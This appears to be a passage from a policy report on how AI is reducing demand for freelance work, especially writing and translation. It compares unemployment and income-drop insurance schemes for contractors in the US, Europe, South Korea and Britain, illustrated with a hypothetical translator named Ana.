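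Early studies of freelance platforms found that demand fell within months of ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou reported that Upwork freelancers in exposed occupations won 2 percent fewer new contracts and earned 5 percent less a month, with larger losses among those with the best records. Stevens reports that *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found large declines in postings for writing, coding and image creation. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) puts the fall for image creation at 17 percent, and cites research by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for writing and translation fell most sharply for short jobs. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such studies, found that translators lost work and earnings while web developers gained both.

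*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It tracks 49,610 freelancers who won at least one Upwork contract in 2022, covering 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. It measures each type of work's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least half. Translation was the most exposed.

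After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the work most exposed to AI won about 7 percent fewer contracts, relative to freelancers in work with no exposure. In the final year of data, the gap was nearly 10 percent. The sample leaves out everyone who started after 2022, so some of the lost contracts may have gone to newcomers instead of to AI. But it also leaves out people who closed their accounts, who may have lost the most.

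Siddiq and Zhang also examined whether clients still cared who did the work. They divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: self-description, credentials such as degrees and past jobs, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that used these parts to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win. They rebuilt the model with every possible combination of the four parts and averaged how much each part added to the prediction.

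In the most exposed work, the first three parts together came to count for about 7.8 percent less, and price for 1.1 percent more. Some of that fall is automatic, because the parts have to add up to predicted demand, which also fell. A better test compares freelancers within the same type of work. Those with strong profiles used to win more contracts than those with weak ones. In the most exposed work, that advantage shrank by about 6 percent more than in unexposed work, and by about 10 percent more in the final year. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers, though this is statistically clear only in the final year.

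The researchers call this commoditization. If AI lifts everyone's work to a similar standard, clients have less reason to pay for experience. The researchers saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, which weakens the evidence because some freelancers will have rewritten theirs since 2021. The problem is smaller for degrees and past jobs, which change slowly, and for reputation, which the researchers reconstructed quarter by quarter.

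For someone like Ana, this would be a lasting loss. A translator with ten years of good reviews could once expect work to return after a quiet spring. If clients now choose mainly on price, those reviews help her less in finding work, and the work that returns may pay less.

Demand is shifting between types of freelance work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. In 43 of 63 types of work, the pattern was consistent with AI replacing freelancers: work common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork, and work rare in ChatGPT gained it. The other 20 types went the opposite way. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, mobile development and video gained the most share. Web development, for which *AI and jobs* reported gains just after ChatGPT's release, lost the most.

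The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers complement each other. Most of their figures are shares, so a type of work can gain share while the total shrinks. The total did shrink between early 2023 and early 2025.

Chin and colleagues also found that fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52 percent higher than other projects of the same type posted in the same month. A posted budget may differ from what the freelancer earns, but larger projects could leave freelancers depending on fewer projects for their income. Someone who does one project for 6,000 instead of four for 1,500 each earns the same amount, but would lose all of it if that project were cancelled.

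### Does working alone make income less stable?

To tell whether AI is moving work from jobs to projects, researchers would need to follow people's monthly income as they move from a job into contract work. None of the studies in this research does this, though they do cover related questions.

In Siddiq and Zhang's data, freelancers won no contracts in 52 percent of the quarters observed. Their work may be less irregular than this suggests, because someone who won no contracts in a quarter may have been busy on an earlier one, working for clients elsewhere, or back in a salaried job.

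Revenue among solo founders has become more unequal. Using data from the payments company Stripe, Carey (2026) reports in *Solo founding is at an all-time high* that median revenue in the first six months of a one-person startup fell by 23 percent in 2025, while revenue for the top tenth rose by 19 percent. Founders in the top tenth took in 61 times as much as the median founder in 2025, up from about 34 times four years ago. These figures don't show whether any one founder's income is unstable, since a founder who takes in 500 every month has a low but steady income. They also cover incorporated startups, so they are a weak guide to freelancers.

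AI has directly created one kind of irregular work. Developers need people to label images, transcribe speech and check outputs, and platforms divide much of this into tiny paid tasks. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed several hundred Egyptians who do this work. They earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, and about three quarters said they depended on that money to pay their bills. Nearly half also had another job.

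The researchers measured how much each person's platform pay varied over three months by dividing its standard deviation by its average. For the largest group, this figure was above 100 percent. A worker who earned 0, 20 and 100 dollars in successive months would be in that group. Ana's figure was 85 percent in her worst year, so she would fall outside it.

This probably overstates the problem. Raymond and colleagues counted missing months as zero, and most respondents had used the platforms for less than seven months, so someone who joined shortly before the survey could appear to have had months without pay. Late payment also adds to the swings. One worker described waiting 39 days for a platform to release earnings, then until the start of the next month for the money to arrive. The survey does show that some work created by AI pays very unevenly, but it took place in 2024 and had no earlier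 round, so it can't show whether pay was becoming less stable.

People also move from self-employment back to jobs. In *Is technology fueling self-employment*, Bachmann and Milasi found that workers in 31 European countries were more likely to enter solo self-employment if their occupations were more exposed to AI, and also more likely to return to a job. If 100 people leave jobs to work alone and 90 others go back, the number working alone rises by only 10, but 190 people have changed status. The data run from 2014 to 2019, before ChatGPT, so they describe an earlier generation of AI. Bachmann and Milasi suspect that many low-paid workers become self-employed because they can't find a decent job, which would make a later return to employment welcome.

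### What is established

More Americans are working alone in fields where AI use is high, but nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have had a job. Nobody has measured whether their incomes are less stable than they would have been in those jobs either. They probably are, since the Federal Reserve found that self-employed people's incomes vary more often than employees', but people who choose self-employment may differ from people whose firms push them into it.

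The evidence that AI is the cause is strongest for the fall in demand for particular freelance services, especially writing and translation, where several studies using different methods reach similar conclusions. It is much weaker for the movement of people out of jobs, which remote work and poor hiring could also plausibly explain. Palagashvili recommends linking firms' survey answers about AI to records of their hiring, layoffs and pay. Those records don't cover workers after they leave the payroll, so a full test would also have to track their income afterwards.

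The two changes create different insurance needs. A consultant who has just gone solo may mainly need help through gaps between projects, and cover that continues if they return to employment. A translator whose clients now use AI is more likely to need protection against a lasting loss of income.

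## Can unemployment insurance cover people who have clients but no employer?

A consultant between projects and a translator whose clients now use AI have different problems, but an American unemployment office would probably reject both their claims. A claim has to pass four tests, and a contractor can fail any of them.

The office first adds up covered wages, meaning pay on which an employer owed unemployment tax, over a base period, usually four recent calendar quarters. Clients pay no unemployment tax on a freelancer's invoices, so a full-time freelancer's total is zero. By year three Ana's old salary is too far back to count, and the 52,000 she earned in year two never counted. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, notes that shopkeepers, estate agents and ride-hailing drivers fall outside the system for the same reason.

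The office then asks whether the claimant lost the job involuntarily. Ana had covered wages when she went freelance, but she resigned, and states generally deny benefits to people who quit without a reason the state accepts. Since then she has had no employer who could lay her off.

Claimants must also be available for work and looking for it. Ana spends her empty months looking for clients, but the office expects job applications and can stop paying someone who refuses a suitable job. Senator Coons's office (2026) says states may make an exception and let some claimants keep their benefits while they work full-time on starting a business. The No BOSS Act, which would let more people do this, passed the House of Representatives unanimously in April 2026, according to Senator Husted's office (2026). The bill would help a laid-off employee become a freelancer but would not help a freelancer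 who later runs out of work.

For the last test, claimants report their earnings each week, and the office reduces or stops their payment accordingly. Ana would have little to report in her four empty months, but she receives nothing because she has already failed an earlier test.

### How partial benefits work

The weekly test also allows people to claim when they have lost only some of their work. A typical formula is:

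weekly payment = full weekly benefit − (earnings that week − disregard)

The disregard is an amount of earnings that the state ignores. Someone who earns less than the disregard gets the full benefit.

An employee who used to earn 56,000 a year, in a state that replaces 50 percent of earnings, would get a full benefit of about 540 a week. Suppose the state disregards weekly earnings up to a third of that, or 180. If the employer cuts the employee's hours and pays 300 this week, the benefit falls by 120 to 420, for a total of 720. If the employee earns 500, the benefit falls to 220, and the total is still 720. Between 180 and 540 in earnings, extra work adds nothing to the employee's income. If the state also stops paying once earnings reach the full benefit, someone who earns 540 takes home 540, which is 180 less than if they had worked slightly less.

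Weekly accounting works poorly for project work. Ana earned 1,500 in March. If she qualified for the same benefit and March had exactly four weeks, spreading the work evenly would give her earnings of 375 a week and a benefit of 345 a week, or 1,380 for the month. Doing all the work in the first week would give her no benefit for that week and 540 for each of the other three, or 1,620. Employers mostly set their employees' hours, but Ana could choose the pattern that paid her more.

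Many states also run work-sharing programmes, officially called short-time compensation. A firm that would otherwise lay off a fifth of its staff can cut everyone's hours by a fifth, and each worker then gets a fifth of the full unemployment benefit. The firm has to apply and certify the cut. If a translation agency reduced its salaried translators' hours by 40 percent, they could receive 40 percent of their benefit, but Ana would get nothing if the agency sent her 40 percent less work for the same reason.

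### What happened when the United States covered contractors?

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance excluded, including freelancers and gig workers. The economist Koustas wrote that the program largely followed a 1974 law on unemployment after disasters but was unprecedented in scale. Koustas and colleagues had found from tax records that about 11 percent of the workforce did some kind of gig work.

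The programme replaced each of the tests that contractors fail. Applicants could document past income with a tax return instead of an employer's wage reports. They had to certify that they were out of work, or had lost work, for a reason connected to the pandemic, but they didn't need to have been laid off.

States based the weekly payment on past income, but paid at least half of the state's average unemployment benefit. Many recipients got only this minimum. Congress added $600 a week to all unemployment benefits until July 2020, and $300 a week from early 2021. In the months between those supplements, the minimum was low. Marketplace's *Unemployment recipients aren't getting support they're eligible for, report finds* (2020), covering a review by the GAO, reported that payments were below the federal poverty line in 29 of the 41 states with data.

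People who combined a job with freelance work often received less than full-time freelancers, because anyone who qualified for ordinary unemployment insurance had to take that instead. Someone who had earned $5,000 from part-time teaching and $40,000 from translation could receive a benefit based only on the $5,000, or about $48 a week at a 50 percent replacement rate. Congress later added $100 a week for people in this position, though states could decline to offer it.

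The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, puts the number of people receiving benefits from the programme at 14.6 million at its peak in August 2020 and 5 million a year later. The peak figure is probably too high. The GAO found that officials had been miscounting claims, partly because a person who claimed for several past weeks at once could be counted several times. JPMorganChase uses a measure that depends less on any one week. It found that the programme accounted for roughly 40 percent of all unemployment claims while it lasted, and cost $80 billion in 2020. The programme ended in September 2021, although 21 states had pulled out that June or July.

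Many people waited a long time for the money. According to the GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022), some went months without income while states set up the programme. In two of the four states that the GAO analysed, Black applicants were half as likely as white applicants to receive benefits. Those who were paid described the support as critical. A permanent scheme might avoid some of the delay by collecting income records before people needed to claim.

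Fraud was a serious problem. For most of 2020, states paid largely on the applicant's own word, and there was no employer to dispute a false claim. Congress didn't require proof of past work until the end of that year. The GAO later estimated fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes at between $100 billion and $135 billion. That range includes claims in the names of ordinary employees, so it doesn't show how much of the fraud involved this programme. Much of it was identity theft by organised criminals, which is a different problem from a real freelancer pretending to have no work. Better identity checks would help stop the criminals, but they wouldn't show why Ana had no work in September.

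### Did the payments make people work less?

Economists estimated that each extra dollar of the new benefits led self-employed recipients to earn 30 cents less. They compared places on either side of state borders, where people faced similar conditions but states had paid out the benefits differently. By that estimate, a freelancer who received $1,000 would have earned $300 less and ended up $700 better off.

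JPMorganChase instead examined whether recipients of the pandemic programme responded more strongly than people on ordinary unemployment insurance. It found no clear evidence that they did, and concluded that the programme had successfully insured people against lost income. The two results are compatible, because employees on unemployment benefits also work less than they otherwise would. Together, they suggest that the programme did lead contractors to work less, but that the effect was not unusually large.

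But the pandemic was a special case. Governments had banned weddings, so nobody had to work out whether a wedding photographer's empty April was genuine. Some people also worked less because they stayed at home to avoid infection, whether or not they received benefits. In a normal year, a benefits office would have to judge each empty month without an obvious common cause. Even under the pandemic programme, Ana's claim for her empty September would have been weak unless she could connect it to the virus.

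### Can gig work replace the insurance?

Some people insure themselves by taking gig work when other income falls. In *Alternative Insurance*, Dao and Wilson (2026) used a survey experiment and compared American cities that had Uber with cities it had not yet reached. They found that access to gig work reduced participation in public disability insurance, food assistance, and a separate income benefit for poor people who are disabled or elderly.

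Earlier research on the same roll-out found that laid-off workers were 3.8 percent less likely to receive unemployment benefits once Uber was available. The effect also appeared among people who returned to a regular job within a year. *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net*, from the Foster School of Business, therefore describes driving as mostly a bridge between jobs. Nickerson, one of the researchers, sees the finding as a sign that people would rather work for somewhat more money than live on benefits alone.

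Lower participation doesn't necessarily mean people are better off, because a driver's earnings can push a household over the limit for food assistance and leave it with little more money than before. Dao and Wilson also found that the effect was weaker where the local labour market was weak. Driving may help one translator through a month without work, but when a local recession leaves thousands of people short of work at once, more of them want to drive and fewer people can afford rides. Dao and Wilson conclude that gig work doesn't replace social programmes as protection against downturns that affect everyone.

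This kind of insurance is worth even less to someone who already lives on gig work, because the work they would fall back on is the same work that has become scarce.

### Should joining be compulsory?

European countries have covered the self-employed in normal times for years, on very different terms. Jara and Tumino, in *Atypical work and unemployment protection in Europe*, sorted 28 countries by the rules that applied in 2017:

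| Access for the self-employed in 2017 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Compulsory | Croatia, Czechia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Only some groups | Ireland, Lithuania, Portugal |
| Voluntary | Austria, Denmark, Romania, Slovakia, Spain |
| None | Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Malta, Netherlands, UK |

The table covers only general unemployment insurance, so it leaves out separate schemes such as the one Belgium had for self-employed people facing bankruptcy, forced closure or economic difficulties. Some rules have also changed. Spain made its scheme compulsory for most self-employed people in 2019, and Italy and France have since created separate schemes for lost self-employment income.

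The main choice is whether to make all cover voluntary or only a top-up. In Denmark freelancers choose whether to join an unemployment fund at all, which leaves the whole scheme open to adverse selection. In Sweden everyone has basic cover and can join a fund to add cover linked to their income. Someone with a three-year contract can skip this top-up but still helps to pay for the basic cover, so adverse selection can raise the price of the top-up without threatening the whole scheme.

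Low enrolment in a voluntary scheme would not by itself prove adverse selection. Freelancers might stay out because they have savings, don't know the scheme exists or doubt that it would ever pay them. Comparing the risks of people who join with those of people who don't would be more informative.

Compulsory unemployment insurance doesn't guarantee that freelancers who pay contributions will receive benefits. In Greece, cover was compulsory, but the self-employed faced stricter conditions than employees, and Jara and Tumino report that many people who were entitled to the benefit never received it.

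Portugal instead lets a contractor who works for a single client claim if that client ends the contract against the contractor's will. The client can then confirm the loss much as an employer confirms a layoff. This would work for a translator who depends on one agency. It would not help Ana if each of her five agencies sent her a fifth less work, because no contract would have ended, even though she would lose as much income as if one agency had dropped her.

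To estimate the effect of wider cover, Jara and Tumino applied a computer model of these countries' taxes and benefits to household survey data from each one. They set one worker's earnings to zero, added the benefits the household would then receive, and compared household income before and after. They then repeated the calculation as if self-employed people had the same insurance as employees. In countries that had excluded the self-employed, the simulated households kept substantially more of their income and were less likely to fall into poverty.

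The result is good evidence that the gap in cover matters, but weaker evidence of what a real scheme would do. The model leaves out the possibility that insured people would work less. It also treats unemployment as a complete loss of earnings, whereas Ana earned something in most months of her bad year. The study's definition of self-employed also excludes anyone with both a wage and freelance income.

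Britain might move out of the table's last row. Its government plans to replace two benefits based on past contributions with a single, time-limited Unemployment Insurance at a higher rate. Self-employed people can currently build up a right to the benefit for people whose health limits their work, but not to the one for jobseekers. The merger could give them unemployment cover for the first time, or it could weaken their cover for long illness. When a Labour MP asked in November 2026 about the effect on low-income self-employed workers, the minister replied that decisions had not yet been made and that analysis would follow (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

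South Korea has extended compulsory cover in stages, by occupation, starting with artists, who joined its employment insurance in December 2020. Insurance agents, home tutors and several other kinds of contractor followed in July 2021, and delivery riders and drivers who work through platforms in January 2022. The worker and the business share the contributions, and a contractor who gives up a contract after a large fall in income can qualify for benefits. This solves part of the trigger problem, but a contractor who keeps working at a lower rate gets nothing.

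Adding occupations one by one leaves out anyone whose work isn't on the list. In July 2025 the South Korean labour ministry proposed covering employees based on how much they earn instead of whether they work at least 15 hours a week. People with several small jobs could ask to have their pay added together. Someone with three jobs of ten hours a week fails the hours test at each one, but could pass an income test on the total. The same principle would suit freelancers with several clients, provided the tax authority learns what each client paid soon enough for the insurer to use it.

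### What would the Wyden bill do for Ana?

In October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's finance committee, proposed an overhaul of American unemployment insurance as a response to AI. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), ordinary unemployment insurance would cover more types of worker, and a new jobseeker's allowance would support those still left out, including gig workers.

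The first change depends on who counts as an employee. Wyden's 2025 version of the plan, which the new bill builds on, would have made every state use the "ABC test". Under this test a worker is an employee unless the business can show all three of the following:

- The worker is free from its control.
- The work is outside its usual business.
- The worker has an independent trade.

A translation agency would struggle to show the second, because translation is its business. It would have to pay unemployment tax on what it paid Ana, and she would build a record of covered wages. A carmaker that hired her directly to translate a manual would probably not owe the tax. The 2025 plan would also have made states treat the end of a temporary assignment as a layoff, which could make finishing a project a valid reason to claim benefits.

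The new bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits. States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and, when a claimant works part of a week, disregard earnings worth at least a third of the weekly benefit. The weekly benefit would be at least 75 percent of the claimant's average weekly earnings over the 13 weeks of their best quarter in the base period, up to the state's maximum.

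That formula gives unusually high benefits to people with uneven incomes. Suppose all of Ana's clients counted as employers and she claimed at the start of year four. She earned 10,500 in the last quarter of year three, her best that year. Her benefit would be 0.75 × 10,500 ÷ 13, or about 606 a week, more than the 577 a week she averaged over the whole year. A colleague who earned the same 30,000 in equal monthly amounts would get about 433. Using the best quarter protects employees who lost hours before they were laid off, but it could pay freelancers more in a month without work than they earn in an average month. A benefit based on the whole year's income would avoid this.

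If Ana's clients did not count as employers, she would need the jobseeker's allowance. The 2025 plan's version would have paid $250 a week for up to 26 weeks to people who were wholly or partly unemployed and looking for work, according to Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). The federal government would have paid the full cost. People entitled to a smaller unemployment benefit could have claimed the difference, which would have helped the translator with a part-time teaching job.

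At $250 a week, Ana would receive about $4,300 for her four months without work, a little over 17 weeks, raising her year-three income from $30,000 to $34,300. When unemployment was above 7.5 percent, people with a documented history of self-employment could have claimed a supplement that brought their total benefit to roughly 75 percent of their average weekly income in the last full tax year. Ana earned $1,000 a week in year two, so with the supplement she would receive $750 a week, or $13,000 over the four months.

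There is a good argument for paying more in a recession, because a month without work is then less likely to be the freelancer's choice. But the unemployment rate is a poor guide to whether a particular trade is in trouble. If AI halved demand for translation while the rest of the economy did well, Ana would get 4,300. The allowance also doesn't replace the 6,000 a year she seems to have lost for good, because it ends when she finds work, however little it pays.

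The 2026 bill addresses lasting losses with "Transition Wages", which would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports up to 26 additional weeks of support and cites another account that says it could last up to two years. The benefit is designed for people whose jobs have disappeared. A freelancer whose rates have fallen has not lost a job, so the benefit's value to contractors would depend on how officials define displacement.

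The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Blake notes that Republicans control the Senate committee it would have to pass. If it became law, states would have until January 2028 to meet the new benefit standards.

Other proposals would also widen the existing system. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before Wyden's announcement, calls for higher and longer benefits and for eligibility rules that are broader and more uniform across states. It cautions against a separate programme for people who lose work to AI, partly because it would be hard to decide who qualifies. This would be harder still for contractors such as Ana, because a client who stops calling usually gives no reason, whereas a firm that lays off its translators may give one. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) adds that uncertainty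 about how fast AI will displace workers does not justify waiting.

### Can self-employed people create their own unemployment?

The main objection to all these schemes is that freelancers can choose to become unemployed. An employee who wants to live on benefits has to get laid off, which requires the employer's cooperation. A freelancer like Ana can stop answering clients' emails, or claim benefits for a holiday she had already planned.

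Suppose a scheme pays 2,000 for each empty month, and each member has one every two years through no fault of their own. Each member then has to contribute 1,000 a year. If being insured leads members to take one more empty month every four years, the contribution rises to 1,500. The scheme can still operate, but honest members pay 50% more, and some of them will leave if joining is voluntary. The objection is therefore much more serious for voluntary schemes than for compulsory ones.

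How much freelancers would do this in normal times is unknown. Evidence from the pandemic suggests a moderate response, but those payments were temporary, and freelancers could not plan time off around them. A permanent scheme would give people time to learn what qualifies.

The economists Kolsrud and Spinnewijn argue that many gig workers have few resources besides unemployment insurance when they run out of work. A payment that keeps someone from missing the rent does more good than the same payment to someone with a year's savings, so it can be worthwhile even if it makes some people work less. They also distinguish people who choose gig work from people who do it because they can't get a regular job. The second group needs insurance more.

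Better rules could limit the problem. A one-month waiting period would make it pointless to claim for a short holiday, but it would also cut Ana's cover from four months to one. She would get nothing for February or September, and would be paid only for the second half of her May-to-June gap. Asking clients to confirm that they had ended a contract would catch some false claims, but it would exclude people whose clients order less without ending the contract. Each safeguard that makes contract work look more like a job also ends cover for some of the losses that contractors most often suffer.

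## Which schemes insure drops and gaps in project income?

Unemployment insurance requires an event that ended the work, and contractors often can't show one. Income-drop insurance pays out when income falls instead. The clearest example is Italy's ISCRO, an Italian abbreviation for "extraordinary allowance for income and operational continuity". It covers freelancers whose profession has no pension fund of its own and who therefore pay into a general fund at INPS, the national social security institute. Bollettino ADAPT's *L'ammortizzatore sociale per i lavoratori autonomi (Iscro)* (2021) traces the design to a bill that CNEL, an official advisory council on the economy and labour, drew up with freelancers' organisations. Parliament adopted the scheme as a trial for 2021 to 2023 and made it permanent in 2024.

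### How ISCRO turns a bad year into a payment

INPS's *Circolare n. 84* (2024) sets out the current conditions. The main ones are:

- The applicant's self-employed income last year was below 70 percent of its average over the two years before.
- That income was no more than €12,000.
- The applicant has had an active VAT number for the same work for at least three years.
- The applicant is up to date with contributions, draws no pension and does not belong to another compulsory scheme.

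The €12,000 ceiling rises with prices and is €12,749 in 2026, according to INPS's *Circolare n. 4* (2026). Freelancers can apply between 15 June and 31 October. They then receive six monthly payments and cannot claim again in the two calendar years after the year the payments began.

The law sets the benefit at 25 percent of past income "on a half-yearly basis", which is ambiguous. Bollettino ADAPT took it to mean that a quarter of half a year's income had to last for all six months. On that reading, someone who used to earn €24,000 a year would get €3,000 in total, or €500 a month. INPS decided otherwise. In an example in INPS's *Circolare n. 94* (2021), a yearly income of €6,000 is halved to €3,000, and 25 percent of that, €750, is the payment for each month. The trial used the applicant's latest certified income, whereas the permanent scheme uses the average of the two years before the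 bad one:

monthly payment = 25% × (average yearly income ÷ 2)

The payment ranges from €250 to €800 a month, limits that had risen to about €256 and €818 by 2026. The formula is very generous below the upper limit, because it pays people one and a half times their previous average monthly earnings. But anyone who averaged more than €6,400 a year gets the maximum of €800 a month, or €4,800 in total.

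The size of the fall makes no difference either. INPS illustrates the 70 percent test with a freelancer who earned €10,000 and €11,000 in two years and then €7,000 in the third. The average of the first two years is €10,500, and 70 percent of that is €7,350, so the freelancer qualifies. The formula would pay this person €4,800 for a fall of €3,500. If the freelancer had earned €350 more, the payment would have been zero. A freelancer whose income is close to the threshold in December therefore has a strong reason to delay an invoice until January.

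ISCRO has one clear advantage over partial unemployment benefits, which shrink as a claimant earns more. A freelancer who finds a large project while receiving ISCRO keeps the full payment. But the payments stop if the freelancer closes the business or takes a salaried job covered by another compulsory scheme.

### What would Ana get?

If Ana's figures are in euros, she earned €48,000 and €52,000 in her first two years, so her average is €50,000 and the threshold is €35,000. Her year-three income of €30,000 falls below the threshold, which meets the trigger, but she gets nothing because it is more than twice the income ceiling.

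Without the ceiling, the formula would give her 6,250 a month, which the upper limit would cut to 800. She would receive at most 4,800 against a 20,000 fall in income. Payments would start in the second half of year four, when her income had already recovered to 44,000.

Ana would still have to contribute 0.35 percent of her self-employed income at the current rate, or 609 over her four years. Her contributions would help pay for benefits to freelancers with very low incomes, but she could claim only if her income fell by about three quarters.

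The trigger also works poorly for lasting losses. Suppose rates drop and a translator's income falls from 48,000 to 32,000 and stays there. Ignoring the ceiling, the first year at 32,000 qualifies, at 67 percent of the earlier average. A year later the average is 40,000, and 32,000 is 80 percent of it, so the translator no longer qualifies. A gradual decline might never qualify. If income falls by 20 percent every year, it is always at least 71 percent of the average for the previous two years, yet after five years two thirds of it has gone. A longer reference period would catch more of these losses, but it would make new freelancers wait longer for cover.

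### Why have so few people claimed?

The trial had stricter tests than the permanent scheme. Income had to be below half of a three-year average and no higher than €8,145, and applicants needed four years with a VAT number. Zucaro (2025), in *Reddito, discontinuità e professionalità*, reports how many people applied:

| | Claims | Refused | Received at least one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,078 | 5,044 | 3,826 |
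| 2022 | 2,512 | 1,474 | 903 |
| 2023 | 1,262 | 797 | 310 |

The fund had almost 300,000 freelancers, according to a press report reproduced by Confprofessioni (2021), so about one in a thousand received a payment in 2023. Part of the decline was to be expected, because claims in 2021 were based on income from 2020, the worst year of the pandemic, and nobody could claim twice during the trial. By 2023 the pandemic had also lowered the average income against which INPS measured a fall.

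Freelancers have to register with the fund as well as pay into it, and many who had paid were refused for not registering, regardless of their income. CNEL's *Disposizioni in materia di welfare dei professionisti iscritti alla Gestione separata* (2025), a bill to amend the scheme, attributes 3,263 of 5,539 refusals to missing registration. If all those applicants had met the other tests, almost two thirds more people would have been paid during the trial. INPS removed this obstacle in March 2026 with its *Messaggio n. 1129* (2026), which instructs offices to pay applicants who have contributed, whether or not they have registered.

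Spending was far below what Parliament had allowed. Even if all 3,826 people paid in 2021 had received the full €4,800, the cost would have been about €18 million, against a limit of €70.4 million. For 2023 the same calculation gives €1.5 million, against €19.3 million. The contribution rose from 0.26 percent of income in 2021 to 0.51 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 0.35 percent. In its annual report for 2024, cited by Zucaro, INPS concluded that the contribution looked too high for so little use.

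The permanent scheme has looser tests but a tighter budget. Its limit for 2026 is €20.8 million, enough to pay about 4,200 people the maximum amount. INPS has to stop approving claims if it expects to exceed the limit, so the money could run out in a recession that hit many freelancers at once.

Zucaro, a legal scholar, calls ISCRO a hybrid of insurance and assistance, because freelancers pay for it themselves but only those with low incomes can claim. That is a fair description, and it explains much of the poor match between contributions and benefits. Zucaro also objects that the scheme:

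- leaves out lawyers and other regulated professions, whose members often suffer from late payment;
- has taxed the benefit since 2024, although the recipients are poor;
- has made training optional, which weakens the link between the payment and finding better work;
- gives no real protection to someone whose client suddenly ends a contract.

Some professional funds already give their members more protection. The notaries' fund, for example, can top up a notary's fees to a set share of the national average. This suits notaries because their fees are officially recorded, whereas no one keeps such a record for translators.

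### Would a wider scheme cost much?

INAPP, a public institute that studies labour policy, tested a broader version that it named "ISCRO 2.0". INAPP's *Policy Recommendations Report*, completed in December 2021, describes a scheme that would cover all self-employed people, including shopkeepers, artisans and farmers. This would raise the number of potential recipients from around 400,000 to over 5 million. Unlike ISCRO, it would also credit recipients with pension contributions for the months they receive the benefit.

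The institute simulated a sample of the Italian population year by year until 2070. In the simulation, contributions of 0.51 percent bring in four to five times what the benefit costs, so a rate of about 0.10 to 0.13 percent would have been enough. The number of people receiving some kind of unemployment benefit rises by 3 percent, and poverty among the self-employed barely changes. Women make up 38 percent of the self-employed in the simulation's first decade but 57 percent of recipients.

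The wider scheme costs little mainly because INAPP kept the trial's strict income tests and low payments, so the surplus does not show that good income-drop insurance is cheap. The model also does not account for people working less or reporting less income in order to qualify, which matters more for shopkeepers who take cash than for translators whose clients want invoices. Still, the surplus is large enough to raise the ceiling or the payments without raising the contribution.

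### Paying for the days between contracts

A scheme can also insure gaps in project income directly, without first checking whether the worker's income was low over the whole year. Italy has a separate allowance of this kind for performing-arts workers, but INPS pays it the following year, whereas France pays during the gap. The Italian allowance is at most €57.32 a day for gaps in 2025.

French stage and screen workers, known as *intermittents du spectacle*, move between employers on contracts that may last only a day. They are legally employees, so each employer pays contributions and certifies their hours. To qualify for unemployment benefit between contracts, they generally need 507 hours of work in the previous 12 months, or about 63 eight-hour days. They can draw the benefit for up to a year, after which the unemployment office counts their hours again. Workers who fall even one hour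 short normally have to rely on less generous rules.

The office works out each month how many days to pay. For technicians, the basic formula is:

unpaid days = hours worked that month × 1.4 ÷ 8

A sound engineer who works 40 hours in a 30-day month loses seven days of benefit and receives it for the other 23. At €50 a day, that adds €1,150 to the month's wages. Concentrating the work in one week can raise benefits under the weekly rules of American unemployment insurance, but not under this scheme, because the calculation uses hours. Wages and benefits combined are also subject to a monthly limit.

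Ana could not join, because she sends invoices instead of signing employment contracts. If the same rules covered her and she charged 40 an hour, her 30,000 would represent 750 hours, well above the minimum. At 50 a day, she would receive 5,950 for the 119 days in her four empty months, ignoring waiting periods, and most of it would arrive while she was short of money. But if her hourly rate fell from 40 to 27 and her hours stayed the same, she would get no extra days of benefit.

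The French scheme costs much more than ISCRO. Around 2010, France's national audit office estimated that benefits exceeded contributions by about €1 billion a year, for roughly 100,000 recipients. Supporters reply that this figure overstates the cost of the special rules, because many of these recipients would otherwise claim ordinary unemployment benefit. On that basis, the body that runs French unemployment insurance later estimated the extra cost at about €320 million.

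A bigger concern is that employers can use the scheme to pay part of their wage bill. For example, a production company that needs an editor for 20 days might sign a contract for 12 and expect the editor to finish the job while drawing benefit for the other eight. The company saves eight days' wages, and the editor may agree in order to be hired again. French auditors have also found people, known as *permittents*, who worked for the same broadcaster more or less permanently on a chain of short contracts.

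The sociologist Pierre-Michel Menger found that, across the performing arts, the number of workers and contracts grew much faster than the total amount of work. Insurance could have caused this by making short contracts cheaper for employers. But more people wanting to work in the arts could also explain it, so it is weaker evidence than the audits of individual employers. Charging employers more when their workers claim more, as American states do, would reduce the incentive to use short contracts. This would be harder to apply to freelancers with many clients, since no single client causes the gap in income.

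### What can a tax office do quickly?

Britain showed in 2020 that a government can pay self-employed people within weeks if it uses tax returns it already holds. Under the Self-Employment Income Support Scheme, the tax office averaged each person's trading profits over up to three past tax years. The first grant covered three months at 80 percent of that average, up to £2,500 a month. The government announced the scheme in late March and opened claims in mid-May. The tax office told people whether they qualified and how much they would get, and most claimants had the money within days of claiming.

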